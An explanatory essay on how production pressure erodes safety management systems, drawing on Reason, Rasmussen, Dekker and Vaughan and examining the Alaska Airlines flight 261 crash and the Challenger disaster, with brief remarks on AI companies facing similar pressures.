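# Production pressure and the erosion of safety management systems, from mines and aircraft to AI development

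## Safety management systems and the pressure to produce

A safety management system is the formal set of policies, roles, risk assessments, checks and corrective actions that an organisation uses to control its hazards. Airlines, chemical plants, mines and nuclear power stations run such systems, often because the law requires it. Production competes with safety work for the same money, time and attention. Investigators of major accidents have repeatedly found safety systems that looked complete on paper but did little in practice, and they have often traced the weakness to pressure for output. Companies that develop the most capable AI models now write their own safety policies while competing to release products, so the same pressure could weaken their safety work.

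### What a safety management system contains

In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, expects its member states to require safety management systems of airlines, airports, aircraft manufacturers and air traffic services. ICAO's guidance describes the purpose of such a system as dealing with risks systematically before they turn into accidents, and divides it into four components with twelve elements in total. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) extends the requirement to certified heliports and international operators of remotely piloted aircraft from 26 November 2026.

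In the United States the workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), set comparable duties for chemical plants in February 1992. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) gave the aim as protecting employees by preventing chemical accidents or minimising their consequences. The current text, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (the online edition of US federal regulations), has fourteen elements. They match ICAO's components only roughly:

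| Component | ICAO's elements | Nearest elements of the US chemical rule |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy and objectives | Management commitment; accountability and responsibilities; key safety personnel; coordination of emergency planning; documentation | Emergency planning and response |
| Safety risk management | Hazard identification; risk assessment and mitigation | Process safety information; process hazard analysis; operating procedures; permits for welding and other hot work |
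| Safety assurance | Performance monitoring; management of change; continuous improvement | Mechanical integrity (upkeep of equipment); management of change; pre-startup review; contractors; incident investigation; compliance audits |
| Safety promotion | Training and education; safety communication | Training; employee participation; access to information despite trade secrets |

The US rule has almost nothing in the top row, with no element on management commitment or on who in senior management is accountable for safety. ICAO has such an element, and its guidance adds that managers demonstrate commitment through their decisions and the resources they allocate. Production pressure affects those decisions most directly.

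Suppose a plant holds 1,500 pounds of chlorine, the quantity at which the US rule begins to apply. The plant has raised its flow over the years, and a relief valve, which vents a vessel before pressure can burst it, is now too small. The employer first compiles written information on the process, including its safe upper and lower limits and the design basis of its relief system. A team then carries out a process hazard analysis. It must have expertise in engineering and operations, and at least one member must have worked with this process. The team goes through the plant piece by piece and asks what would happen if pressure rose too high. It finds the undersized valve and recommends a larger one.

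The employer must now resolve the recommendation, document how, write a schedule for the work and tell the affected operators and maintenance staff. A larger valve is a design change, so a management-of-change review must cover its technical basis, its effect on safety, any new procedures, the time needed and who may authorise it. Before chlorine goes back in, a pre-startup review confirms that the equipment matches its specification and that the operators are trained. Maintenance staff then inspect the valve at regular intervals and record the date, the inspector's name, the serial number and the result. At least every three years, an audit checks that the plant's procedures are adequate and that people follow them. The employer must also renew the hazard analysis every five years.

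The rule gives a manager short of money more room to postpone repairs than audits. Audits are due every three years and hazard analyses every five, and incident investigations must begin within 48 hours, but corrective work need only be done "as soon as possible". An employer must deal with the hazard analysis recommendations before starting up a new plant, but may keep an existing plant running with defective equipment if it takes the necessary steps to assure safe operation.

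### Production pressure and its forms

Production pressure means demands for output, speed or lower cost that compete with safety work for money, time and attention. It takes several forms, which affect the safety system in different ways.

Output targets affect what people pay attention to. James Reason, a University of Manchester psychologist whose accounts of accidents shaped much of the field, used the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster as an example in *Achieving a safe culture* (1998). The operators had recently won an award for delivering the most kilowatts to the grid, and Reason counted it among the sources of their blind confidence on the night of the explosion.

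A deadline weakens safety faster, by removing the time for checks. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, described the crew as overworked, undermanned and under strong pressure from management to meet a tight docking schedule at Dover.

Budget cuts can weaken safety without anyone breaking a rule, which makes them harder to see. The organisation buys cheaper equipment, overhauls it less often or trains staff less thoroughly for emergencies, and the effect may not appear for years. Bonuses influence individual choices. *A System Dynamics Analysis of the Westray Mine Disaster* (Cooke, 2001), a study of a fatal Canadian coal mine explosion, cites research that treats rule-breaking as economically rational because a manager who meets the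 production target collects a bonus and a worker who takes a short cut has an easier job.

Competition underlies many of the other forms of production pressure. Reason reports estimates by the psychologist Patrick Hudson that oil exploration and production returns perhaps 8% or less on investment at very low risk, 12% at moderate risk and 15% at high risk. These are round figures for one industry, but if they are roughly right, a company that operates at very low risk earns little more than bank interest, and many firms will operate at moderate risk and occasionally exceed it.

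In practice the forms occur together. In one of Reason's scenarios, an aircraft technician has to check a fuselage for cracks at night. The work stand is broken, there are no strong lights, the shift is short-handed and the aircraft is due to leave. He walks underneath with a flashlight and misses a crack. He has broken company procedure, but Reason places most of the responsibility on the company, which had made it impossible to do the job while following the procedure.

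### Erosion: the system on paper and the system in use

That inspection took place, and its record could look much like that of a proper one. A safety system erodes when it protects less well than it did, whether or not its documents and procedures change. The erosion shows in the difference between the written system and what people actually do.

*Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety* (Lyneis and Madnick, 2009) presents a simulation model in which safe behaviour depends on both how far people follow the rules and how well the rules would work if everyone followed them. People can therefore comply fully with a poor rule and still be unprotected. Some old figures from nuclear power suggest that poor rules are common. Reason cites an industry analysis of 180 significant events in 1983 and 1984, which assigned about half of the root causes to human performance problems. Deficient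 procedures or documentation made up 43% of those problems, and failure to follow procedures made up 16%.

Production pressure is one of several causes of erosion in safety management systems. In the Royal Navy of the later nineteenth century, captains won promotion by keeping their ships shiny, and crews took the watertight doors off their hinges and polished them until they no longer kept out water. An inspector who checked only that the doors were in place and polished would have missed the fault. Reason (1997) says that organisations tend to repeat any technique that reduces their collective anxiety, whatever its actual effect. An audit can become such a technique.

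### Culture, climate and two kinds of accident

Much of the difference between a safety management system on paper and the system in use is called safety culture, meaning the shared assumptions and habits that determine how an organisation treats hazards in practice. Safety climate is a narrower term, which Lyneis and Madnick trace to a 1980 study by the psychologist Dov Zohar. He defined climate as the perceptions that employees share about their work environment and that guide their behaviour. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, in which a typical item is "my supervisor tells me when I am not working safely".

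Many studies blur safety culture and safety climate by measuring culture as shared attitudes to safety, which is close to climate. The difference matters because surveys record what people perceive and may miss an assumption that everyone shares. Reason wrote that the Chernobyl operators had never learned to be afraid. Staff like that could plausibly have given very favourable answers to a safety questionnaire.

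Process safety, which concerns rare, large events such as explosions and toxic releases, should also be distinguished from everyday injury prevention, which deals with falls, cuts and crushed fingers. In aviation, ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) similarly separates the employer's duty to look after people at work from the management of risks to the operation of aircraft. Reason makes a corresponding distinction between individual accidents, in which the person who errs is often also the victim, and organisational accidents, which have many causes at many levels of a company and can harm people outside it.

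The defences also differ. Miners and builders work close to visible dangers and tend to stay wary of them, while control-room operators work far from the hazard, behind alarms, automatic shutdowns and containment walls. A low injury rate, which is a lagging indicator (a count of harm already done), therefore gives little information about the condition of those safeguards. Leading indicators, which track the safeguards before harm occurs, give more.

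### Why production tends to win

Reason began his explanation with the fact that every organisation divides limited resources between production and safety. He thought the two goals were compatible in the long run, but in the short run spending on one can leave less for the other, and he saw reasons why managers would tend to favour production. The results of spending on production are fairly certain, and more so than those of spending on safety, because chance plays a large part in whether an accident happens. Managers also get quick feedback on output, which is rewarding when the figures are good. Feedback about safety is mostly negative, intermittent and often deceptive, and may become compelling only after a disaster.

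The organisational theorist Karl Weick called safety a "dynamic non-event" because it takes constant work to keep the outcome stable, but when that work succeeds, there is nothing to see. People conclude that nothing is going on and expect the same if they carry on as before. In a quiet period, the maintenance budget or the spare shift can then look like waste.

A few years without a fatal accident are weak evidence that an airline's safeguards are sound. In 1998 Reason put the fatal accident rate in commercial aviation at around one per million departures, steady for 25 years. At that rate, an airline with 100,000 departures a year would have about a 90% chance of getting through any one year without a fatal accident. If its safeguards decayed until the risk doubled, the chance would still be about 82%. The chance of five such years in a row would be about 61% at the original risk and 37%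 at the doubled risk. Managers could therefore cut safeguards for years and take the absence of fatal accidents as confirmation that the cuts were safe.

Reason borrowed a name for this pattern, "the unrocked boat", from the anthropologist Constance Perin, who had used it for the gradual erosion of safeguards in the largely uneventful years before the 1988 Clapham Junction rail crash in London. He applied it widely, even to Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995. Shortly before the collapse, the bank's London managers noticed that tens of millions of pounds were unaccounted for in the Singapore office's dealings. The group treasurer later admitted that balancing the books should have come first, "but there was always something else more pressing".

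Reason selected these cases with hindsight, and all of them ended badly. Quiet years that led to nothing leave no inquiry report, so the examples cannot show how often a quiet period leads to erosion. Production pressure also does not always erode safety. Reason himself described research by Todd La Porte and colleagues on US air traffic control, a large electricity utility and two nuclear aircraft carriers, all of which did hazardous work under considerable time pressure with very few errors. His account gives grounds to expect organisations to favour production over safety, but evidence is needed to establish how strongly they do so and what restrains them.

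### Latent conditions and the Swiss cheese model

The damage from a decision that favours production usually stays hidden at first. Reason distinguished active failures from latent failures, which he later called latent conditions. Active failures are errors and violations by pilots, operators and crews that have an immediate bad effect. Latent failures are weaknesses that designers, managers, regulators or maintenance staff leave in a system long before any accident, and they do harm only when combined with a local trigger. Reason compared them to pathogens resident in a body. The more of them a system has, the more likely it is that some combination will meet its trigger, and people in higher positions have more opportunity to create them.

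He acknowledged that the comparison's terms were vague and that it would be of little use if investigators could identify latent failures only after an accident. He said it needed general indicators that people could measure beforehand and link to accident rates across many kinds of system.

In the Swiss cheese model, each layer of defence, whether an alarm, a procedure, an inspection or a trained operator, is a slice of cheese between a hazard and the people it could hurt. Every slice has holes. Active failures open holes that soon close, while latent conditions can leave holes open for years. An accident happens when holes in all the slices briefly line up and the hazard passes through. This explains why well-defended systems seldom fail, and why an accident is rarely caused only by the last person to make a mistake.

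The model is limited in how it explains why the holes line up. Cooke takes it to mean that they line up by chance, and the image does suggest that. If they did, multiple defences would be very strong. In a plant with four layers, each out of action 10% of the time independently of the others, all four would be down together only 0.01% of the time.

Now suppose the plant spends a tenth of its time under heavy production pressure, and each layer is down for half of that time. The layers do better in calm periods, so each is still down 10% of the time overall. All four are now down together about one time in 160, roughly sixty times as often as before. An auditor who checked each layer separately and averaged the results over the year would find no difference between the two cases.

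By 1998 Reason had recognised this difficulty. He argued that because the layers of a defence are spread across an organisation, only something equally widespread can weaken them all, and that culture was the most likely candidate. A poor culture can open holes in every slice and, worse in his view, leave known holes uncorrected. He listed time pressure and cost-cutting among the forces that push people towards the same accidents repeatedly. His argument about culture answers the objection about chance, but the image of the slices does not itself explain why holes should multiply over the years, or why an organisation that has cut one safeguard should go on to cut the next.

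## Gradual drift towards the limit of safe operation

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, attributed the multiplying holes in the defences to pressure to cut costs. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) argued that this pressure had been moving organisations towards an accident before the chemical disasters at Flixborough and Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion and the capsizing at Zeebrugge, rather than independent failures happening to coincide. This movement, now usually called drift, is a gradual shift in working practice towards the limit of safe operation, by steps that each look reasonable.

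### Three boundaries and two pressures

Rasmussen observed that instructions never settle every detail of a job. People choose their methods and timing, and they hardly ever follow the rules to the letter. He pointed out that civil servants can strike simply by working to rule. People's choices vary with local conditions, and he compared this variation to the Brownian motion of molecules in a gas.

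He drew the available choices as a space with three boundaries. At the boundary of economic failure, the work costs more than the organisation can afford. At the boundary of unacceptable workload, the job demands more than staff can or will do. At the boundary of functionally acceptable performance, people can lose control of the hazard, and an accident may follow if they cannot regain it in time.

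Two pressures, which Rasmussen called gradients, act inside this space. Management pushes for efficiency, which moves work away from economic failure. Workers look for easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from the workload boundary. People find out what saves money or effort through everyday variations in how they work. Suppose a crew skips a second inspection on a busy night. The aircraft leaves on time, nothing goes wrong, and the crew does the same on the next busy night. They would have dropped a change that took longer. Over many crews and years, keeping the changes that save money or effort moves work towards the safety boundary, where there is no daily warning comparable to a budget overrun or a tired workforce. Safety campaigns push the other way, but Rasmussen thought they work only while someone keeps them going.

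A calculation with invented numbers shows how hard the drift is to notice. Suppose a crew starts 100 units from the limit. Each month its practice shifts at random, typically by about 5 units in either direction, and pressure adds a steady 1 unit towards the limit. After 25 months the drift has moved the crew 25 units, but random shifts alone would typically have moved it about as far. Even an observer who could measure the crew's position perfectly would need about 100 months before the drift reached two standard deviations of the random movement, a common statistical threshold. That is also how long the crew takes, on average, to reach the limit.

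### Why layered defences hide the movement

Rasmussen saw that layered defences contain single failures and so remove the warning those failures would give. If a crew breaches one defence while the others hold, the breach has no visible effect, so people may not notice it. He concluded that where cost pressure dominates, layered defences are likely to degenerate systematically over time.

The crew also cannot tell how close it is to the limit, because that depends on what other people have done to the rest of the defences. A technician may skip a test because an alarm would catch the fault, while the people who maintain the alarm postpone their work because the technician tests for the same fault. Either decision would be fairly safe alone, but together they could leave the fault undetected.

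Rasmussen's diagram of the Zeebrugge disaster shows the same drift on a larger scale. A shipyard added equipment, trucks carried excess loads and the ferry took too many passengers, all of which affected its stability. Managers transferred the ship to a port with a different berth and put the crew under time pressure, and docking practice changed. Separate departments and companies made these decisions, each trying to save money or time in its own operations, and nobody involved could see the whole pattern. Rasmussen believed that if an extra precaution had prevented the final error, another ordinary variation would very likely have triggered the accident later.

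This explains why the holes in the Swiss cheese model multiply under steady pressure: the remaining layers hide the effect of each new one.

Rasmussen's model was a diagram without equations. Morrison and Wears (2017), in *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem*, turned it into a system dynamics model, a computer simulation in which quantities build up or drain away over time and affect one another. They put a simulated safety system under pressure to improve performance and ran it through various scenarios. In their account, the pressure shifts the boundary of what the organisation accepts, and can leave it "flirting with the margin", at very high risk of catastrophic failure. The simulations reproduced the behaviour Rasmussen described and pointed to some ways of improving safety. This is a useful check that his verbal argument is coherent, but it is not independent evidence that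 real organisations drift, because Morrison and Wears built the model from that argument.

### Dekker's drift into failure

Sidney Dekker, then at the Linköping Institute of Technology, developed the idea for industries that already have very few accidents. His paper *Why we need new accident models* describes "drift into failure" as the greatest remaining risk in aerospace. He argued that such accidents grow out of normal people doing normal work, in organisations trying to reconcile staying safe with staying in business. People judge each small change against the last practice that worked, not against the original standard. The next section covers a related idea, normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a standard because nothing bad has followed.

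Gradual drift can go unreported because staff report what looks abnormal, and after a few changes, what was once a departure from the rules looks normal. Dekker therefore doubted that more incident reporting would do much for industries that are already very safe, even where staff can report without fear.

### Alaska Airlines flight 261

Dekker's main example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-83 airliner that crashed into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000. All 88 people on board died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003).

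On MD-80 series aircraft, a motor tilts the horizontal tail by turning a long screw inside a nut of softer metal. Nothing else does this job, so if the nut's threads wear through, the pilots lose control of the aircraft's pitch. To prevent this, mechanics greased the screw and, at longer intervals, measured the play between screw and nut, which indicates how much thread has worn away. On the aircraft that crashed, about 90% of the nut's thread had worn away before the rest sheared off. Since the last measurement, the nut had worn at an average of 0.012 inch per 1,000 flight hours, about twelve times the expected rate.

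Alaska tied both tasks to routine inspections, known from the most frequent to the least as A, B and C checks. The NTSB reconstructed how the intervals changed:

| Date | Task | New interval (flight hours) | What changed | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | Greasing | 700 | Every second B check | Starting point |
| March 1985 | Wear check | 5,000 | Every second C check | Part of the programme that the regulator first approved |
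| March 1987 | Greasing | 500 | Every B check, with B checks now further apart | Stricter than the manufacturer's 600 to 900 hours |
| July 1988 | Greasing | 1,000 | B checks abolished; greasing at every eighth A check | None found |
| By July 1988 | Wear check | About 6,400 | C checks every 13 months, with no limit in flight hours | No documents available |
| February 1991 | Greasing | 1,200 | A checks every 150 hours instead of 125 | None found |
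| December 1994 | Greasing | 1,600 | A checks every 200 hours | None found |
| April 1996 | Wear check | About 9,550 | C checks every 15 months | Maintenance histories of five aircraft |
| July 1996 | Greasing | About 2,550 | Separate schedule, every 8 months, with no limit in flight hours | Manufacturer's new interval of 3,600 hours |

The greasing interval in 1996 was about five times as long as in 1987. Most of the increases came when the airline rescheduled a whole package of work that included greasing the screw. The April 1996 review put two other greasing tasks with a history of defects on shorter schedules. The wear check had no such history, so it was rescheduled with the rest of the package. The NTSB objected that an absence of recorded trouble should not justify checking a critical part less often.

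The manufacturer's 3,600-hour greasing interval had a similarly weak basis. In 1964, the designers of the DC-9, the MD-80's predecessor, specified greasing every 300 to 350 hours, and the first maintenance plans set the interval at 600 to 900. An industry and regulatory review later raised it to 3,600 by extending the interval for a package of tasks. The official who chaired the review board testified that reliability data supported the longer interval, but that nobody had analysed the tasks one by one. The review did not consider the earlier interval of 600 to 900 hours, and the manufacturer's design engineers did not know about the new one. Alaska then cited the 3,600-hour figure to its inspector at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, who accepted it. Each party relied on a check that another had not really made, as in Rasmussen's account of layered defences.

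Part of the lengthening came from flying the aircraft more, without any decision about maintenance. The interval between wear checks rose from 26 months to 30, or about 15%, but in flight hours it rose from 6,400 to 9,550, or nearly half. At the 1996 rate of use, the old 26 months would already have meant about 8,300 hours, so busier flying accounts for roughly 60% of the added hours. Alaska was the only US carrier with no flight-hour limit on either task, so its schedule allowed more hours between maintenance as its aircraft flew more.

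The last wear check on the accident aircraft took place in September 1997. A mechanic and an inspector measured 0.040 inch of play, the permitted maximum, and the work card called for a new nut. The airline did not stock the part, and the aircraft was due back in service within days. On a later shift, a lead mechanic crossed out the replacement, reasoning that 0.040 was within limits, and ordered a recheck. Five new measurements gave 0.033, and the aircraft returned to service. Even at the normal wear rate, a nut at 0.033 would have passed 0.040 before the next check 9,550 hours later. The aircraft flew nearly 9,000 more hours before the accident, and the next check was not due until March 2000.

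### How well the case fits

The NTSB found that insufficient greasing caused the wear, and listed both extended intervals and the FAA's approval of them as contributing factors. A longer greasing interval leaves less margin for error. If a mechanic misses one greasing, the screw goes 1,000 hours without fresh grease on a 500-hour schedule, and about 5,100 hours on Alaska's last schedule.

The mechanic responsible for the last greasing, in September 1999, told investigators that the job took about an hour. The manufacturer estimated about 4.5 person-hours. At his base, mechanics usually did the work in the evening, outdoors, from the basket of a lift truck. Dekker treated these conditions as part of normal work, which is plausible. But the greasing was either not done or done inadequately, and failing to carry out the schedule is a different problem from lengthening it.

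The lubrication interval alone does not seem to have caused the wear. *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (The Seattle Times, 2000) compared airlines after the post-crash inspections. US Airways greased its screws every 2,500 hours, as Alaska did, and had no reportable problems in 62 aircraft, while Alaska had six in 34. If those six had fallen at random among the 96 aircraft, all would have been Alaska's only about once in 700 times. The two fleets surely differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that both the quality and the timing of Alaska's maintenance mattered.

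Dekker also wrote that nobody broke a rule in extending the wear-check intervals and that even the regulator concurred. But the Board found that the FAA had repeatedly allowed the extensions without good reason, according to The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002). Approval explains why the steps felt normal to the people taking them, but it is poor evidence that the steps were reasonable, especially since the investigation found no supporting papers for three of the four greasing extensions. Dekker's claim that each step made local sense is an inference for those years.

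### Hindsight, unknown limits and a theory that fits everything

An airline sets intervals for many maintenance tasks and lengthens some of them without harm. After a crash, an investigator can pick out the one series of changes that ended in disaster and call it drift. Retelling can also make the trend look steadier than it was. Dekker gave the 1987 greasing interval as 1,000 hours, but the NTSB gave it as 500, so his version leaves out the one change towards more frequent greasing.

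Knowledge of an accident may also affect how inspectors judge an organisation. In September 1998 the US Department of Defense surveyed Alaska Airlines and praised its programme for monitoring maintenance as "strong oversight". In April 2000, two months after the crash, FAA inspectors found that the airline had no functioning programme of this kind and that its audits were late and incomplete. The two reports do not show whether the airline had deteriorated, the first team had missed the faults, or the second had looked harder because 88 people had died.

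Dekker was aware of the problem of hindsight and criticized the NTSB for it. He argued that faults are easy to find after a crash, and that the useful question is why competent people did not see them as faults beforehand. His own account has the same weakness, since he too began with the crash and worked back. But the dates and intervals come from maintenance records, and the changes were made before anyone knew the outcome. Hindsight therefore affects the choice of this series, and the motives people read into it, more than it affects the numbers.

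No one knew beforehand where the safe limit lay, either. People can observe that a margin is shrinking without knowing its size, but they cannot say when it will run out. Rasmussen's main recommendation was to identify the boundaries of safe operation and make them visible to the people working near them. His argument about layered defences suggests that this is difficult, because each person's boundary moves with other people's actions. Flight 261 had a numerical limit on play, but there was no reliable figure for how often to measure it. The NTSB later concluded that even the manufacturer's interval of 7,000 to 7,200 hours had been too long. After the crash, the FAA ordered a check every 2,000 hours, and the NTSB was not sure that this was short enough.

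A harder objection to answer is that a theory of drift fits every accident but predicts none. Dekker wrote that all open systems are continually adrift within their safety limits. If that is literally true, finding drift before a crash does not distinguish the airline that crashed from the ones that did not. Analysts could also wait until they know the outcome before describing an organisation that tightened its standards as adapting, or one that relaxed them as drifting. A later section deals with the wider problem of studying only disasters.

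Rasmussen's version is easier to test because it makes predictions that could be wrong. He expected defences to decay where cost pressure is dominant, which a study could test by comparing organisations under heavy and light pressure. He also expected people to use up an added safety margin by adapting to it, as he thought drivers do with anti-lock brakes. His model would be wrong if margins under strong pressure usually stayed where engineers had put them. Flight 261 can't be used to test either prediction, since it is a single case that Dekker chose because it ended badly.

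### What would count as evidence beforehand

To detect drift before an accident, an organization needs a written record of the original limit and the reasons for it, and has to compare later practice with that record instead of with last year's practice. Evidence of drift would be a series of changes in one direction, justified by the lack of trouble so far and not by any measurement of the hazard. It would be stronger if the changes followed production, as the flight hours between wear checks did. Reversals after bad readings would count against drift, and so would relaxations based on tests. In the 1960s, the DC-9's manufacturer relaxed a limit after examining the hazard. Early screws were wearing too fast, so it ran full-scale tests, hardened the screw and set the permitted play at 0.040 inch, well above the 0.0265 inch it had expected after 30,000 hours.

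An auditor applying this standard in July 1996 could have identified drift in Alaska's greasing schedule from the airline's own files. The same auditor might well have found drift at US Airways, whose screws turned out to be sound. A finding of drift is therefore a reason to measure the safety margin directly, and nobody has established from this case how often such a finding would be a false alarm.

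Choosing what to measure is also difficult. In *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, Krasnovsky (2026) discusses software operations, where useful signals such as effort and remaining margin are often shares of a total. He argues that standard anomaly detection methods can confuse a safe trade-off between shares with a build-up of risk. For example, a fall in testing from 10% of staff time to 5% and a fall in new development from 60% to 55% are both five percentage points, but the first halves the testing. Software also changes so quickly that a fixed set of measurements can go out of date before the rare accident it should warn of. The paper is a proposal and does not show that such monitoring prevents accidents.

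On the MD-80, mechanics could already measure this wear directly. A new screw and nut have 0.003 to 0.010 inch of play. At the expected wear rate, an original set on the accident aircraft should have had roughly 0.021 to 0.028 inch in September 1997, after 17,699 flight hours. Mechanics found 0.033 to 0.040 inch. The mechanic who took the first reading later told investigators that he had never seen so much wear, even on aircraft three times as old. But until July 2000 airlines did not have to record readings within the limits, so they could measure the wear at every check without keeping the figures that would have shown a trend.

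## Normalisation of deviance and knowing violation

Alaska Airlines seems to have lengthened its maintenance intervals without noticing a problem, whereas NASA's engineers knew of one in the space shuttle's booster rockets. They repeatedly found heat damage after flights, analysed it and recommended flying again, until the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who summarised her research into those decisions in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), called this process the normalisation of deviance.

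### Normalisation, drift and the amoral calculator

In Vaughan's account, a work group first treats a sign of trouble as evidence of increased risk. It then analyses the problem, finds reasons to think the equipment can tolerate it and officially accepts the risk. If nothing bad follows, that decision becomes the standard for judging the next sign of trouble. The group believes throughout that it is following the rules, although an outsider comparing its latest decision with the original standard would see a large departure.

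Drift, as Rasmussen and Dekker described it, is a change in working practice. It can happen without anyone noticing that practice has changed, as when Alaska Airlines flew its aircraft more and the flight hours between wear checks increased. Normalisation is a change in what people judge acceptable, and in the case Vaughan studied it began with damage they had seen. The two often occur together, because each time people accept something new, practice can drift further.

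A manager may also break a rule knowingly because it pays. Vaughan calls such a manager an "amoral calculator", a term from a 1984 paper by Kagan and Scholz. Suppose that skipping a repair saves $50,000, and the regulator has a one-in-ten chance of finding out and imposing a $200,000 fine. The expected fine is $20,000, so the amoral calculator skips the repair. A fine above $500,000 would change that decision, but it would have no effect on a manager who had come to see the unrepaired equipment as normal, because that manager would not think they were violating a rule.

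Vaughan found that researchers had often assumed, but seldom tested, the calculator model, in which managers weigh costs and benefits before breaking a rule. One analysis of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies found that people had carefully weighed costs and benefits in only two. In surveys using invented scenarios, the threat of punishment deterred managers in some situations. But the scenarios identified the act as a violation and described its possible consequences for the manager, information that managers at work often lack.

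### How NASA came to accept O-ring damage

Each shuttle booster was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup to the first. The original standard was that no hot gas would touch the rings. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, neither NASA nor the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, expected any contact.

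Cost had influenced the design from the start. In 1973 NASA's selection board ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design, development and verification. NASA chose the company because it was the cheapest, and judged the technical weaknesses easy to correct. In 1977 a pressure test showed that the joint opened slightly when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He also wrote two memos that his branch chief signed and sent to his superiors in 1978 and 1979. In the first, he warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. The commission found no reply to either memo.

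The decisions that followed moved the standard in steps:

| Date | What engineers learned | What NASA and Thiokol decided |
|---|---|---|
| November 1980 | The second ring might not seal once pressure passed about 40% of the expected maximum | NASA still classified the joint as having a backup |
| November 1981, flight STS-2 | Hot gas had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inch, the deepest erosion ever found on one in a joint between segments | The review before the next flight did not hear of it at its top level, and Marshall gave it no tracking number |
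| December 1982 | New tests convinced Marshall's managers that the second ring stopped working when the joint opened | NASA reclassified the joint as having no backup and went on flying |
| February 1984, flight 41-B | Erosion appeared again | Analysis put the worst possible erosion at 0.090 inch. A ring with 0.095 inch missing had held in a laboratory test, so Marshall did not restrict later flights |
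| January 1985, flight 51-C | After the coldest launch so far, with the joints at about 53°F, the most gas yet had blown past the primary rings | Thiokol linked the damage to the cold and called it acceptable |
| July 1985, after flight 51-B | A second ring had eroded in the joint at the nozzle, which meant the primary ring had failed | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, and its booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it for six flights in a row |

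By 1984 the question had changed from whether gas should reach the rings to how much erosion a ring could survive. The engineers supported each answer with calculations and tests, which is partly why the answers persuaded people. One of the managers responsible for the boosters later explained that erosion, once accepted and expected, was "no longer considered an anomaly to be resolved before the next flight" (quoted in Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023, *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*).

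Vaughan gives several reasons why the damage looked less alarming at the time. The shuttle was a new design that NASA meant to reuse, so engineers expected it to come back from every flight with something to fix. They found a local cause for each episode, such as a flaw in the putty that protected the rings, and corrected it. She also writes that most launches had no booster anomalies and that the damage seemed random. That fits the early flights better than the later ones, and by 1985 the trend was strong. Sedlar and colleagues cite a count of erosion on 14 of the 24 missions before Challenger, including five of the first 14 and nine of the last ten.

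### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the next morning's launch might be about 26°F. In a first telephone conference at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time, they said they thought NASA should delay. A deputy at Marshall recommended telling Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager in Houston. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, later told the Presidential Commission that he had decided not to tell him.

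A second conference began at about 8:45 p.m. and linked 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest in their flight experience. They had too few tests to show how the rings would behave at lower temperatures. According to Sedlar and colleagues, managers told them to supply evidence for their concern.

This reversed the usual burden of proof. At an ordinary readiness review, a contractor had to show that its equipment was safe to fly, and NASA officials challenged its case. Now the engineers had to show that the equipment was unsafe. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, testified afterwards that he had not realised until days later how far the company had changed its position. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which applies Vaughan's concept to AI companies,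 attributes the reversal to production pressure.

Thiokol's representatives then muted their line to confer. The company's managers overruled their engineers, then rejoined the call and recommended launching. According to Vaughan, nobody at the other two sites knew that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at those sites had been expecting NASA to stop the launch.

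The engineers had the data to support their case but had not assembled it. After the accident, two commission investigators, neither of them an engineer, compared temperature with damage for every launch. Heat damage to the joints between segments had appeared on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, and on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer. By chance alone, the seven damaged flights out of 24 would have included all four of the coldest only about once in 300 times.

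Even the engineers who opposed the launch had accepted some O-ring erosion. Roger Boisjoly, among the most worried of them, told the commission he had been comfortable with flying under normal circumstances, by which he meant "within the data base we had". That database already included burned rings, and the cold alarmed him because it was outside the range of those data.

### Where the schedule came in

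NASA had won funding for the shuttle in the 1970s by promising Congress a reusable vehicle that would largely pay for itself by carrying commercial satellites. Each flight brought in revenue, so delays cost the agency money. The *Los Angeles Times (1986)* reported the commission's finding that "unrelenting pressure" for more flights grew while NASA was cutting back its safety programmes.

Vaughan argues that this pressure worked mostly through what engineers and managers took for granted. The booster group had growing doubts about why the joint behaved as it did, but a long halt for further tests seemed out of the question. On the night before the launch, the pressure worked the same way on the Thiokol engineers arguing for delay. They knew that expensive launch preparations would begin at midnight, so they set themselves a deadline to finish before then. They divided the charts among themselves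 and faxed them without reviewing them together. NASA managers found errors in the charts that undercut the argument. They were surprised that anyone would hold up a launch on such an analysis, and they challenged it more harshly than usual.

### Does the explanation excuse the managers?

Vaughan at first thought the Challenger disaster was a case of misconduct. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that the commission's report seemed to describe "amoral, calculating managers". After working through an archive of more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents, she concluded that the disaster came from "mistake, not misconduct". She found that the actions the commission had treated as violations followed NASA's own rules, and that nobody had intended harm.

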